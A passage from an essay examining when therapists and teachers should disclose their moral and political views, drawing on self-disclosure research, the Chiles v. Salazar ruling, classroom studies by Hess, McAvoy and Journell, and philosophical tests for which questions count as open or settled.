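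### How much of this applies to moral views

Most of the disclosures in these studies were about therapists' experiences. In the interviews by Knox and colleagues, all 13 helpful disclosures were about the therapist's life, including fly-fishing and childhood holidays at the shore. None was about the therapist's feelings toward the client, even though the researchers had told clients that such statements counted as disclosures.

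However, disclosing an experience can also convey a moral message. One client in that study doubted that her therapist could understand her struggle with drugs, so she asked whether he had ever tried street drugs. He said he had. She was shocked, but came to see him as "a kindred spirit in a way." He had told her only a fact about his past, but she could reasonably infer that he didn't look down on her for using drugs.

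The man who wants to leave his wife might similarly hear "I got divorced at about your age" as permission, even if the therapist regrets the divorce and only meant to show that he understood. In that case, the therapist might mislead the client less by stating his own moral view than by telling the story.

Two studies in Hill and colleagues' review come closer to addressing moral views. In Hanson's 2005 interviews with 18 clients, ten described feeling validated, a category that included "moral solidarity" with the therapist, and five of 17 described feeling invalidated or at odds with the therapist. Kronner and Northcut (2015) interviewed eight gay male therapists about work with a gay male client. The study covered "philosophical" disclosures as well as historical and emotional ones. All eight therapists said the client had experienced disclosures as positive, and six also reported negative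 experiences. These results don't separate philosophical disclosures from the others, and they rest on the therapists' impressions of what their clients felt.

The finding about similarity is hard to apply to moral views, because a therapist can't choose to agree with a client about divorce the way she can choose a similar experience to share. If she discloses her moral views only when they match the client's, she will please clients who agree with her, and the others will learn to interpret her silence as disagreement. If she discloses whenever a client asks, some clients will hear that she thinks they are wrong, and she can't predict their reactions from studies of shared experiences.

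Another problem is that the studies measured whether clients liked the therapist, trusted her and wanted to come back. These are good signs in most treatment, but people tend to give more weight to the opinions of someone they like and trust. A disclosure that improves the relationship could therefore also make the therapist's moral views more influential, and may contribute to value convergence. A study of moral disclosure would need to measure whether clients changed their minds, could give reasons for the change, and felt free to disagree.

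Clients' ratings are also a poor guide to how much a disclosure has influenced them. A client who adopts his therapist's opinion may feel that he has finally worked out what he believes. Ain surveyed 94 former clients and found that those who thought their therapists had disclosed an appropriate amount reported better outcomes than those who thought they had disclosed too little. That is a reason for therapists not to be rigidly silent. But clients who are pleased with their treatment may judge everything their therapists did more favorably, including the disclosures, and the survey can't show whether the disclosures changed anyone's values.

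Some of the practical advice from this research seems to apply to a therapist who decides to say what he thinks about leaving a marriage. Hill and colleagues tell therapists to disclose sparingly and briefly, keep the client's needs in mind, turn attention back to the client afterward and watch for the reaction. Their advice to focus on similarities would not fit, because it could lead the therapist to hide the disagreement that the man asked about.

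### Politics in the therapy room

Some researchers have studied political views in therapy, especially since the 2016 US presidential election. For a 2018 article, the psychologists Nili Solomonov and Jacques Barber surveyed about 600 American patients, both Democrats and Republicans. Most had talked about politics with their therapists. Patients who believed that their therapist shared their political views reported a stronger therapeutic alliance, meaning a better working relationship.

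This fits the evidence on similarity, but it doesn't show that therapists should reveal their politics. A patient who already likes his therapist may assume that she votes as he does. Even if actual agreement strengthens the alliance, a therapist who announces her politics will strengthen it with some patients and risk weakening it with others. Patients who learn that they disagree with their therapist may also leave therapy before anyone surveys them.

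A therapist usually has less need to disclose a political view than an experience. If she wants to seem more human to a client, she can mention a hobby such as fly-fishing, which few clients would object to. A client who learns how she votes is also likely to infer her opinions about religion, the family and people like him, and she may not hold some of them.

When a client asks how the therapist voted, he may want to know whether he can speak freely. An immigrant who fears deportation may want to know that the therapist doesn't want him deported. A client with unpopular views may fear her contempt. The therapist can respond to either fear directly, and may find that the client no longer cares about her vote. With the immigrant, though, a vague promise to respect all views could sound evasive. If she can honestly say, "I don't want that to happen to you," she can reassure him without discussing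 the rest of her politics.

### The rule against imposing values

Professional codes deal with moral views mainly through a rule against imposing them. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics tells counselors to be aware of their own values, attitudes, beliefs and behaviors and to avoid imposing them on clients. It also bars them from referring a client elsewhere solely because of the counselor's personal values. If a counselor disapproves of divorce and a client is considering one, the counselor can't refer the client to a colleague for that reason alone and has to find a way to work with the client.

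Imposing a value is different from disclosing it. Suppose the man asks his therapist, "Do you think it would be wrong to leave her?" If the therapist said, "Yes, and I couldn't help you do it," he would be imposing his view, because the man would have to give up either his plan or his treatment.

But the therapist could also say that he thinks promises like this should usually hold, that he has heard only one side of the marriage, and that he will help think it through whichever way the man is leaning. He would then be disclosing a moral view without penalizing the man for disagreeing. This would probably meet Kessler's test for genetic counselors, which allows advice but forbids pressure and deception.

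The therapist's answer could still put pressure on the man. After two years of treatment, he may dread disappointing his therapist, even if the therapist qualified the answer. The effect also depends on how the therapist behaves afterward. If the therapist becomes a little cooler whenever the man talks about finding an apartment, he is imposing his view through selective reinforcement.

The therapist also has less authority on this question than the man may assume. The therapist may have learned something in his training about how children cope with divorce, which he can share as information. But his training doesn't make him an expert on when people may break promises, and he has probably never met the man's wife. These are good reasons to answer modestly, but not to pretend he has no opinion.

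The therapist can sensibly begin by asking what the man hopes to learn from the answer. The man may want reassurance that his therapist won't despise him, or someone to blame if the decision turns out badly. A verdict on divorce wouldn't help much in either case. The therapist has a much better reason to answer if the man says he has thought hard about the question and wants someone else's view. Asking "What do you think?" yet again would then treat a serious question as a symptom.

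The code's rule allows the therapist to answer or openly refuse. The research doesn't show which is better for clients, but it counts against a refusal that leaves the man feeling foolish for asking. If the therapist prefers not to answer, he can explain that he doesn't want his opinion to replace the man's own judgment, and keep helping him with the question.

### *Chiles v. Salazar*

State law can also limit the views that therapists express, and a US Supreme Court ruling on March 31, 2026 made some of these limits harder to defend. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a Christian counselor whose treatment consists only of talking, challenged a Colorado law against "conversion therapy" for minors. The law prohibits licensed counselors from trying to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity.

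The Court ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one. *The First Amendment in Therapy*, in the Syracuse Law Review, explains that the majority found the law discriminates by viewpoint as applied to her talk therapy, because counselors may affirm a client's identity but may not try to change it. The Court rejected the argument that Colorado was regulating only professional conduct. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Court held that such a law has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve compelling interests. That test is very hard to meet. Some news reports described the ruling more broadly, saying that the ban violated Chiles's free-speech rights.

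The disagreement is largely about whether a therapist's words are an opinion or a treatment. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, warned against attempts to "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech." Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented because she thought the ruling could undermine states' power to regulate medical care. *Chiles v. Salazar*, an article from the Oxford Human Rights Hub, similarly objects that the Court treated licensed professionals' words as the expression of a viewpoint rather than as part of providing care. Critics can ask why a state that can ban a harmful drug can't ban a harmful conversation that a professional offers as treatment. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* (2026) reports that 27 states have full or partial bans and that the ruling casts doubt on laws like Colorado's.

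Both sides have a point, because talk therapy usually contains both opinion and treatment. If a client asks a therapist about divorce and he says once that he thinks it is wrong, he is mostly giving an opinion. If he then spends 20 sessions trying to get the client to stay married, he is delivering a treatment with a goal. Conversion therapy is much closer to those 20 sessions, so the ruling protects far more than a therapist's right to state a view.

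A general rule against imposing values may be easier to defend than Colorado's law. It doesn't favor one side in a moral dispute, as long as licensing boards apply it equally to therapists who affirm a teenager's identity and those who question it. *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but wrote separately that a more viewpoint-neutral law might raise a harder question. The Court hasn't settled how far a state may go with such a rule.

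The ruling is about what the government may forbid, not whether conversion therapy is good practice. Major medical and psychological associations consider it ineffective and potentially harmful. A counselor with a constitutional right to offer it still has to consider that evidence, and whether a 15-year-old who asks for it is expressing his own wish or one his parents have pressed on him.

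## Whether teachers should tell students their political views

When a high-school student asks his teacher how she voted, the rest of the class hears her answer. Only some of them share her politics, so she can't tailor her answer to one listener as a therapist can.

### Kelly's four positions

In *Discussing Controversial Issues*, Thomas Kelly (1986) described four roles a teacher can take. Under exclusive neutrality, she keeps controversial issues out of the classroom, so she would tell students that the class doesn't discuss elections. Under exclusive partiality, she tries to get students to accept one position as correct, and ignores the alternatives or presents them badly. Under neutral impartiality, she has the class discuss an election and gives each side a fair hearing, but doesn't say which side she supports. Under committed impartiality, she also gives each side a fair hearing,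 but states her own view.

Kelly considered committed impartiality the most defensible of the four approaches. For *Social Studies Teachers’ Views on Committed Impartiality and Discussion*, Miller-Lane, Denton and May (2006) interviewed 12 teachers in a rural county in the northeastern United States. The teachers generally rejected Kelly's call for them to disclose their positions.

Few educators defend exclusive partiality by name. But according to Wayne Journell's *Making a Case for Teacher Political Disclosure* (2016), George Counts called on American schools in 1932 to build a new social order, and John Dewey and other progressive educators condemned this as close to indoctrination. A teacher can also practice exclusive partiality without stating her opinion, by assigning readings from only one side. The serious disagreement is between the two kinds of impartiality, which differ only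 in whether the teacher says what she thinks.

### The teacher as neutral chair

Britain tried a form of neutral impartiality in the late 1960s. Lawrence Stenhouse directed the Humanities Curriculum Project, which developed a course for students aged 14 to 16 when the government was planning to raise the school leaving age. According to *Safari Profiles* (MacDonald, 1975), 36 schools in England and Wales took part in trials between 1968 and 1970.

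The project gave teachers collections of printed and other material on each theme, which it called "evidence." Students studied the evidence and discussed what it meant, with the teacher as "neutral chairman." Verma and MacDonald (1971), in *Teaching Race in Schools*, set out the method's premises: schools should address controversial issues with adolescents, mainly through discussion and not instruction; the teacher should not promote his own view; and the discussion should protect differences of opinion instead of aiming for consensus.

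In a discussion of immigration, for example, a teacher acting as a procedurally neutral chair wouldn't say whether Britain should admit more people. He could ask a student what evidence supported her claim, or introduce a document that the class had overlooked. This still gives him plenty of influence over how students think, and he could steer them toward his own side if he consistently introduced documents that favored it.

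Race was a hard test for the method because a chair who won't say that racism is wrong might seem to give prejudice the same standing as tolerance. Bagley's *Teaching About Race Relations* reports that when specially trained teachers used the project's race materials with this method, students' attitudes shifted toward tolerance by a moderate but statistically significant amount.

This result counts against the fear that a neutral chair leaves students' prejudice unchanged. It is weaker evidence that neutrality itself helped, because the students also got new materials, trained teachers and a lot of discussion. A trained teacher who used the same materials and openly condemned racism might have done better or worse. The result also suggests that teachers can affect students' attitudes considerably without promoting their own views.

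### What students said about their teachers

The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy carried out a much more detailed study of American high schools between 2005 and 2009. It covered 1,001 students taught by 35 teachers at 21 schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Students answered questionnaires before and after the course. The researchers also observed classes, interviewed the teachers and 226 of the students, and telephoned 402 former participants in 2007 and 369 in 2009.

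Some of the teachers mostly lectured, while others had students talk to one another about controversial issues at least a fifth of the time. Students in the classes with the best discussions became more interested in politics, followed the news more often and were more willing to listen to people they disagreed with (Newman, 2017, *Review of The Political Classroom*). Teachers who run good discussions may be better teachers in other ways too, but the finding still suggests that students lose something under exclusive neutrality, whether or not hearing the teacher's opinion helps them.

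In *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, Hess and McAvoy report that teachers were evenly divided over whether it was appropriate to share their political views with students. About 48% of the teachers said they did so. Among students, 54% said their teacher shared views, and 37% said their teacher did so only when a student asked. In *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?*, McAvoy points out that students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher had shared a view.

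Of the 518 students who answered the question, 79% agreed that it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions about the issues in class. In interviews, those who favored sharing felt strongly that a teacher shouldn't push or preach. Students in lecture classes were more interested in hearing their teacher's opinions than students in classes with a lot of discussion. McAvoy guesses that a provocative opinion livens up a lecture, while students who are busy arguing with one another are less interested in the teacher's view.

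About 77% of students didn't think hearing a teacher's view would lead them to adopt it. The other 23% thought they were likely to move toward it, and these students tended to come from poorer families and to score low on political knowledge. 41% of students suspected that hearing a teacher's view would change other students' minds.

Students who expect the teacher to sway some classmates but not themselves are not necessarily overestimating their own independence. Both expectations can be correct. If 23% of a class of 25 would move toward the teacher's view, that is about six people, so every student has classmates who would. It is more worrying that the students who expected to change were those who knew least about politics and had the fewest arguments for resisting the teacher's view. A teacher who hears that three-quarters of students feel immune may not notice this.

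Most students also approved of their own teacher's policy, whether the teacher shared political views or kept them private. In the first follow-up survey, 297 agreed with their teacher's policy, 12 disagreed and 23 weren't sure. Their approval is therefore little help in choosing between the two policies.

Some findings did favor withholding views. Students whose teachers did so enjoyed having to "think more" and work out the issues for themselves, and were more likely to feel a responsibility to participate. But the teachers had chosen their own policies, and those who withheld their views may also have organized more discussion, which would make students feel responsible for participating.

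### Whether students' views moved

Students can report whether they liked a teacher's openness, but they are much less reliable on whether it changed their opinions. One student may gradually absorb a teacher's view and remember having always held it. Another may say that her teacher convinced her when her friends had already been moving her toward that view. Education Week (2025) describes a survey in which only 17% of students called educators "very influential" on their political beliefs, well below parents. That is reassuring about the influence students notice, but it doesn't address critics' fear that disclosure influences students without their noticing.

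Hess and McAvoy had a better check because they surveyed students before and after the course. They found no evidence that classes as a whole moved toward their teachers' ideology. But in schools where nearly everyone had similar politics, students and teachers mostly agreed at the start, which left little room for movement.

A class average can also hide changes in individual students. Suppose three students in a class of 25 each move one point toward the teacher's view on a five-point scale. The average moves by only 0.12 points. If three others react by moving one point away from it, the average doesn't change at all, even though the teacher has changed six students' minds.

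Journell followed teachers during the 2008 presidential election. Two of them told their classes early in the semester whom they were voting for. Mr. Ryan, a conservative whose students mostly supported Barack Obama, stated his views but made sure his students' opinions got equal weight. Mr. Leander supported Obama in a class split between liberals and conservatives. He called Republicans "narrow-minded" and "evil," but never penalized students for conservative opinions. Surveys before and after found no shift toward the teacher's ideology in either class.

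Two classes are too few to detect a modest effect, especially during an election, when students hear about politics from many other sources. One of Mr. Leander's conservative students said that the teacher's bias had made him "more of a Republican." If that is true, Mr. Leander influenced him, but in a study that measures only agreement with the teacher, he would count as evidence that disclosure is harmless.

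The Hechinger Report nevertheless writes that studies show disclosure has little influence on students' political views. Journell is more cautious and calls the amount of data from classrooms with teachers who disclose their views relatively small. The evidence makes mass conversion unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect on less informed students or on a question about which the class has no opinion yet.

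Research on universities often examines instead what students think of instructors who disclose their views. Examples are Hall and Mitchell's *Students’ Preferences and Perceptions Regarding Instructor Self-disclosure in the Classroom* (2014) and Finn's *Student Perspectives on Teacher Advocacy in the Philosophy Classroom* (2023). An instructor might reasonably care what students think, but students can enjoy being persuaded.

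A later study by McAvoy did record students' opinions before and after a classroom activity, though it didn't test what happens when teachers disclose their views. According to NC State's *Political Discussions Focused on Consensus More Comfortable, Less Divisive for Students*, students' views tended to move toward agreement when groups tried to reach a consensus and became more polarized after debates. So a teacher who says nothing about her opinions may still affect what students think by choosing how they discuss an issue. The same method could test disclosure if researchers chose at random which classes heard the teacher's view at the end of a unit. They would need to report results for the less informed students separately and check again months later.

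### Knowing where the teacher stands

Journell's case for disclosure begins with the claim that teachers can't be neutral, because they decide which students speak, for how long and about what material. All four teachers in his 2008 study who refused to disclose their choice of candidate regularly made value statements about parties or candidates. One kept showing Obama's speeches without a Republican response.

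Teachers, like genetic counselors, can't avoid having some influence, but that doesn't justify adding more. Journell, however, thinks disclosure reduces the influence teachers already have. He compares a teacher to a television network. Viewers discount what they hear if they know the network's politics, but otherwise they may accept it as fact. Likewise, a student who knows that his teacher is a Democrat can be on guard when she describes a Republican tax plan.

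During the 2012 election, Journell asked 26 honors students to guess how their supposedly neutral teacher had voted. The teacher had voted for Obama, and Journell had often heard him make comments in class that showed his preference. Nineteen students guessed Obama. Eleven of them based their guess on something the teacher had said, while the other eight relied on his demographics or couldn't explain their guess. Four students guessed Mitt Romney, and three had no idea.

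So 19 of the 26 named the right candidate, but fewer than half of the class had noticed the evidence in the lessons. This supports Journell's claim that many students don't recognize a teacher's slant. It doesn't show that those students believed the slanted statements, because he asked them about the teacher's vote, not the statements.

Knowing how a teacher votes also gives students only limited protection against bias. They know which way she is likely to lean, but not which speech she left out or which statistic she chose because it suited her. A television viewer can change the channel to hear the other side, but a 15-year-old in a government class probably won't hear it unless the teacher presents it. Disclosure can therefore be a useful addition to teaching both sides fairly, but it is a poor substitute for doing so.

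Journell goes too far when he argues that even a teacher like Mr. Leander is unlikely to convert students. He reasons that Mr. Leander's bias is easy to see, and that teachers who use derogatory terms for political groups are unlikely to earn enough respect to change students' opinions. But nearly all the students he interviewed named Mr. Ryan and Mr. Leander among their favorite teachers. A teacher can also do harm without converting anyone. The liberal students in Mr. Leander's class may have learned that contempt is a normal way to talk about opponents, which a survey of their ideology wouldn't detect.

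The other main argument for disclosure is that students benefit from watching an adult hold a political opinion reasonably. They may otherwise see mostly pundits shouting at each other. A teacher who practices committed impartiality can explain which evidence persuaded her, admit what troubles her about her own position, and respond respectfully to students who disagree. Journell thinks students who share the teacher's view learn to take opponents seriously, and those who don't practice arguing with someone in authority.

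A defender of withholding can reply that a teacher can model good reasoning without disclosing their views. Joel Kushner, one of the teachers in Hess and McAvoy's study, had mostly left-leaning students. Korbey's *How Classroom Political Discussions — Controversies, Too — Prepare Students for Needed Civic Participation* describes how Kushner spent one day making the best case he could for abortion rights and another making the best case against. Some of his students ended up giving the anti-abortion argument.

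Kushner's lessons show students how to understand a position, which is most of what they need. But the lessons can't show them how someone stays committed to a position after hearing the best objections. Students could learn that from a teacher's views on other matters, such as whether a novel is good, though the skill may not carry over to questions that make people angry.

### Authority, grades and the student who disagrees

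A teacher's authority is a reason to withhold her political views even if she is scrupulously fair. The legal scholar Stanley Fish, whom Journell quotes, worried that students who hear their teacher state a political position might unknowingly change their behavior. A student who trusts her about the dates of the Civil War has no obvious reason to stop trusting her when she turns to immigration. Even if she tells the class that her opinion is only one among many, the less informed students may remember the opinion better than the warning.

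A teacher's power over grades can also change what students say without changing what they believe. Korbey quotes the political scientist Joshua Dunn, who writes that students "will self-censor to avoid offending the person who controls their grade." A promise to grade fairly helps only if students believe it, and they may not want to risk their grades to test it.

However, students can still censor themselves to please a teacher who withholds her views if they think they know what those views are. Journell cites the philosopher Meira Levinson, who withheld hers while teaching in Atlanta and Boston. Her students were overwhelmingly Democrats, and many assumed that she was a Republican, apparently because she was white and they thought she was wealthy. A student who wanted a better grade might have tried to sound conservative.

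Compulsory attendance makes the state partly responsible for what teachers say. McAvoy argues that a society shouldn't force children to attend school and then use the school to win them over to a party. This is a strong objection to a school that campaigns, but a weaker one to a single teacher who answers a question. McAvoy imagines a teacher, Ms. Vakil, who walks into school in October 2016 with a Hillary Clinton button on her coat and hangs the coat in a closet before class. Students may reasonably think that the school supports a candidate if her colleagues all wear the same button, but a variety of buttons shows them that adults disagree.

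So a teacher has more reason to withhold her opinion when most of her colleagues share it. But she will probably find it easiest to disclose it in such a school, because nobody there is likely to complain.

The effect of disclosure on students with minority views also depends on which side the teacher takes. Suppose three students in a class of 25 support a candidate whom everyone else dislikes. If the teacher says she dislikes him too, those three would have to disagree with both their classmates and the person who grades them to defend him. If she says she voted for him, they may find it easier to speak. Mr. Ryan's disclosure may have had this effect, since he was a conservative in a class that mostly supported Obama. If teachers always disclosed their views, students in the minority would find it easier to speak in some classes and harder in others.

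Some critics of neutrality are concerned with a different minority. Kelly and Minnes Brandes (2001), in *Shifting Out of "Neutral"*, interviewed 12 beginning teachers committed to social justice, and recommend that teachers both highlight the perspectives of subordinated groups and help students learn to deliberate. Drawing on interviews with social studies teachers across the United States, Geller (2020), in *I Can't Just Let Those Things Stand*, also argues that teachers should protect marginalized students during discussions of divisive issues.

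Newman describes a case from Hess and McAvoy's book that shows why they worry. During discussions of affirmative action, classmates dismissed the views of one of the few African American students in the class, and one said, "We don't want to hear your facts." An impartial teacher can't treat that remark as just another contribution, but she can step in without giving her view of affirmative action, because she is objecting to how the students are treating their classmate.

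Harassment from outside the classroom is harder to handle this way. McAvoy recalls teachers in Chicago who wondered in 2015 how to respond to Donald Trump, then a candidate who had said he would deport 11 million immigrants. If they stayed impartial, their Latino students might think they didn't care. If they condemned him, students who supported him might feel unwelcome. A teacher could sincerely tell a frightened student that she wants him in her class and will help him if she can, without telling anyone how to vote. Some students would still want her to say the policy is wrong, and she would have to decide whether their need for that outweighs the risk of making others feel unwelcome.

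The philosopher Harry Brighouse, who had taught a university course on contemporary moral issues for 22 years, explained his approach in Crooked Timber's *Should teachers of controversial issues disclose their opinions* (2014). According to E-International Relations' *Courting Controversy*, he withholds his views partly so that students will believe he has no interest in getting them to agree with him, and partly because he wants a lot of discussion. The sociology teacher who wrote *Courting Controversy* mostly agrees, but will share an opinion after the discussion if a student asks.

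If teachers share their opinion only after the discussion, students can't simply repeat it. This works less well in a high school, where the same class will discuss another topic the next week and may already know what kind of answer the teacher will like.

Disclosure doesn't always dominate a course, though. Alan White, a philosophy teacher who commented on Crooked Timber's *Political Disclosure in the College Classroom* (2025), used to tell his philosophy of religion students at the start that he was no longer religious. He then presented the arguments on both sides so carefully that some students wrote in their evaluations that they thought he was lying about his own beliefs.

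### Pressure to appear neutral

Many teachers decide what to say with angry parents in mind. After the 2016 US presidential election, Alyssa Dunn and her colleagues surveyed more than 700 educators. *Teachers and Trump* (2018), a summary from Michigan State University, reports that school leaders and families put heavy pressure on teachers to handle the result in a particular way or to keep it out of their lessons. Many teachers wanted to talk with students about the election but feared a backlash. Some considered the topic inappropriate or irrelevant to their subject, and others felt they shouldn't or couldn't share their political feelings.

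Dunn's team concludes that a teacher who stays neutral is choosing to maintain the status quo and further marginalize certain groups. The survey is good evidence that teachers felt pressure, but this conclusion needs a separate argument. A teacher who refuses to discuss the election may well leave things as they are, but one who chairs a serious discussion without giving her opinion might lead students to question the status quo, as the British race materials seem to have done. The pressure is harmful mainly because it pushes teachers to avoid the election instead of chairing such discussions.

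That pressure also comes from outside official rules. Chalkbeat's *Teachers, teens not at ease discussing LGBTQ issues in school, survey finds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of 1,500 teachers by the research organization RAND, two-thirds had decided on their own to limit what they said about social and political issues. About half said they were subject to state or local limits. Education Week (2024) reports that among teachers who planned to avoid discussing that year's election in class, only 6% said administrators had told them to and 5% cited a school or district policy.

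Fear can also lead teachers to steer students less openly. Shari Conditt, a government teacher in Washington State, told The Hechinger Report how she handled a video of Trump making vulgar remarks about women, released weeks before the 2016 election. She avoided the word "misogynistic" because conservative parents would have complained, and told students to ask themselves whether they were comfortable with his remarks. She kept to the rule against giving opinions, but most students could probably tell which answer she expected. If she had said that the remarks appalled her and then asked how much a candidate's character should matter, students could have disagreed with her more easily.

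Americans judge a teacher's political disclosure partly by whether they share the teacher's politics. In a national survey from March 2025, analyzed by Torres (2026) in *Americans’ Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools*, 57% of respondents said that public schools should not promote specific political views. The survey also described a tenth-grade government teacher who told his class which presidential candidate he supported, and varied the candidate at random. Among Democrats and Republicans, 55% disapproved when the teacher backed the other party's candidate, compared with 35% when he backed their own party's.

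Torres suggests that teaching in liberal and conservative districts could diverge as a result, even though most people in both say they want impartial schools. Parents who complain only about the other side's teachers leave their own side's teachers free to share their political views. Their children would then mostly hear teachers share views they already hear at home, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing them.

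### Deciding case by case

In an NPR interview, *Politics In The Classroom* (2015), Hess said that some excellent teachers in the study shared their views and others didn't, so there was no single right answer. Several had changed their policy over the years, some starting to share their views and others stopping. McAvoy therefore treats disclosure as a matter of professional judgment. She thinks teachers should consider their students, the kind of school they are in, the research findings, and what they are trying to teach.

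McAvoy also distinguishes sharing a view from advocating it. A teacher shares a view if she presents it as one of many, and advocates it if she tries to persuade students to adopt it. McAvoy allows some advocacy. For example, many teachers in the study urged their students to register and vote, although Americans are free not to.

Her example of a teacher who could reasonably either share his view or withhold it is Mr. Ford, whose twelfth-grade class has spent two weeks on the right to bear arms. The students have read court opinions and arguments for and against restrictions. They are evenly split over whether Congress should bring back a ban on assault rifles when one of them asks what he thinks. Mr. Ford opposes the ban, but says it's for them to decide and asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they disagree with.

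McAvoy thinks that after two weeks of work, these students wouldn't adopt the teacher's opinion just because he told them. His better reason for keeping quiet is that answering might turn a discussion among students into one between the class and him. But he could also have revived the students' discussion by saying that he leans against the ban and is troubled by a poll in which 54% of Americans supported one, then asking whether lawmakers should follow the majority.

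Students would learn more from hearing a teacher explain her view on one policy they have studied than from hearing how she voted. A vote combines opinions on many issues with a judgment of two candidates, and naming it doesn't reveal her reasoning, though it may help students allow for her bias. If a student asks how she voted, she could say that she would rather not name a candidate, and offer to say what she thinks about the policy at the end of the unit.

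Good judgment helps less when teachers don't realize they are giving an opinion. Hess and McAvoy call this "political seepage," which includes sarcastic remarks and partisan jokes. In McAvoy's imaginary example, Ms. Wishner says during an economics lecture that all the indicators show the economy has improved under President Obama, and that anyone who says otherwise doesn't know what they're talking about. Most of the major indicators had improved since the recession he inherited, but wages for the lowest-paid 40% of workers had stayed flat. She presents a disputable judgment as fact, and she probably doesn't think she has shared an opinion.

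McAvoy cites research by Nancy and Richard Niemi, who found that teachers who make such remarks typically don't recall them and think they keep their views to themselves. Telling Ms. Wishner to think carefully before she discloses therefore wouldn't stop remarks she doesn't notice making. She could learn more by repeating Journell's survey in her own class, asking students to write down anonymously how they think she voted and what made them think so.

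## Which questions call for withholding a view

If a student argues in history class that the Holocaust never happened, his teacher should use the evidence to convince him that it did. McAvoy doesn't count this as sharing a political view, because the teacher is correcting a factual error. So a teacher who has decided to keep her opinions to herself still has to work out which questions that decision covers.

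Genetic counselors also have to decide when to withhold a view, and many of them distinguish decisions about treatment from decisions about reproduction. Philosophers of education, who have worked on the problem most fully, have looked for a more general test to separate open questions, on which a teacher should present several answers as serious possibilities, from settled questions, on which she may teach one answer as correct.

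### Persuading a class and telling it what you think

Michael Hand, a British philosopher of education, calls teaching "directive" if the teacher intends to persuade students that a claim is true or false, and "nondirective" if she intends not to. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, points out that a nondirective teacher still wants to change her students. She may want them to understand rival political theories and care which one is right, without trying to persuade them of any particular theory.

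Hand says he never opposed teachers disclosing their views on open questions. Tillson's example is a teacher who says, "I believe that Jesus is the son of God." She endorses the claim, but less forcefully than if she said, "Jesus is the son of God," and so asked the class to take her word for it. If she said, "We believe that Jesus is the son of God," she would also go further than "I believe," because she would be telling the students what they themselves believe. A teacher can therefore use a test for open questions to decide when to stop trying to persuade. Whether she should also keep her opinion to herself depends on other things, such as her students' age and their worries about grades.

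Tillson objects that Hand's definition of directive teaching rests entirely on intention. Under it, two teachers could nod at the same answers and mark the same essays wrong, yet only one would be teaching directively. Tillson would pay more attention to what teachers do, and marking is a useful check. A teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" wrong, but if she would also take points off an essay for opposing a carbon tax, she is treating that question as settled too, even if she sincerely believes she leaves it to the class.

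### Disagreement, reason and public values

The simplest test is the behavioral one Charles Bailey proposed in 1971, which counts a question as controversial if a number of people disagree about it. A teacher can apply this test by reading a poll, without judging who is right. But it also lets people make a question controversial just by denying the obvious. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, mentions a 2014 assignment that asked California eighth graders whether the Holocaust happened or was propaganda for political and financial gain. Since Holocaust deniers exist, Bailey's test would permit the assignment.

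Robert Dearden proposed an epistemic test in 1981 to avoid this result. A question is open, under this test, if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason." Hand defended a version of the test in a 2008 article. He held that teachers should teach what is known to be true as true and what is known to be false as false, and teach nondirectively about everything in between that deserves serious consideration.

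Hand gives two arguments for this, and Tillson rejects both. One is that a teacher who stays neutral wherever people disagree will teach students to base their beliefs on consensus instead of evidence. Tillson agrees with two other critics, Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, that students needn't learn this. A student whose math teacher sets a problem and withholds the answer doesn't conclude that the problem has no answer.

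Hand also argues that if the evidence doesn't settle a question, a teacher can get students to believe one answer only by non-rational means, which amounts to indoctrination. He makes an exception for teachers whom students regard as authorities on the subject. But he accepts that reasonable people hold opposing religious beliefs. Tillson replies that if they reached those beliefs by interpreting ambiguous evidence, a teacher could offer students the same interpretations.

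Tillson keeps the epistemic test on other grounds, for what he calls momentous propositions, which are claims that it is harmful to be wrong about. He imagines that only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A heavy smoker learns from his doctor that he has lung cancer and protests that nobody told him about the risk. The doctor replies, "You never asked." Tillson thinks the doctors had a duty to spread the word, and that teachers have the same duty. *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* (Tillson, 2023) applies this argument to whether masks reduce the spread of airborne viruses. The argument justifies teaching settled facts better than it justifies restraint on open questions, although a student can also be badly harmed by believing a teacher who was too sure of herself.

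A political test relies instead on the public values that democracies depend on, such as political equality and religious toleration. Under this test, a teacher may teach whatever those values imply and should leave open the questions they don't settle. McAvoy draws on the political theorist Amy Gutmann, who argued that a democracy may use its schools to preserve democracy, as long as it doesn't restrict rational deliberation about competing ideas of the good life and the good society. Schools may therefore teach against racism, even if some citizens and parties object.

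The main objection to this test is that a value can be useful to the state without being well founded. According to Bertucio, Hand thinks that instilling liberal values because the state depends on them violates students' autonomy. Bertucio adds that liberalism is one set of assumptions among others. A defender of the test can reply that the state has to run its schools on some principles, and that most parents can accept political equality more easily than whatever principles a philosopher finds most rational.

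Hess and McAvoy use a different political test, which they call political authenticity. They think teachers should present a question as open if it is actively disputed in public life, even if some of the positions are irrational, because students will have to take part in those disputes. This is closer to Bailey's test, but a few cranks wouldn't be enough to make a question open. McAvoy also distinguishes empirical questions from policy questions, and thinks evidence can settle the empirical ones.

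### Five questions

The table applies the tests to five questions as they stand in the United States today. Several entries are open to dispute.

| Question | Behavioral | Epistemic | Public values | Political authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do humans cause climate change? | Open | Settled | No answer | Settled by evidence |
| What should a carbon tax be? | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Should the law allow same-sex marriage? | Open | Settled, if Hand is right | Probably settled | Becoming settled |
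| Is abortion wrong? | Open | Probably open | Probably open | Open |
| Was slavery wrong? | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |

The behavioral test gives the wrong result on climate change, because many people reject the science without good reason. A test based on public values doesn't help much either, since values such as equality and toleration don't settle scientific questions about carbon dioxide. Its supporters can add that schools may rely on well-established science, but that applies the epistemic test to part of the curriculum.

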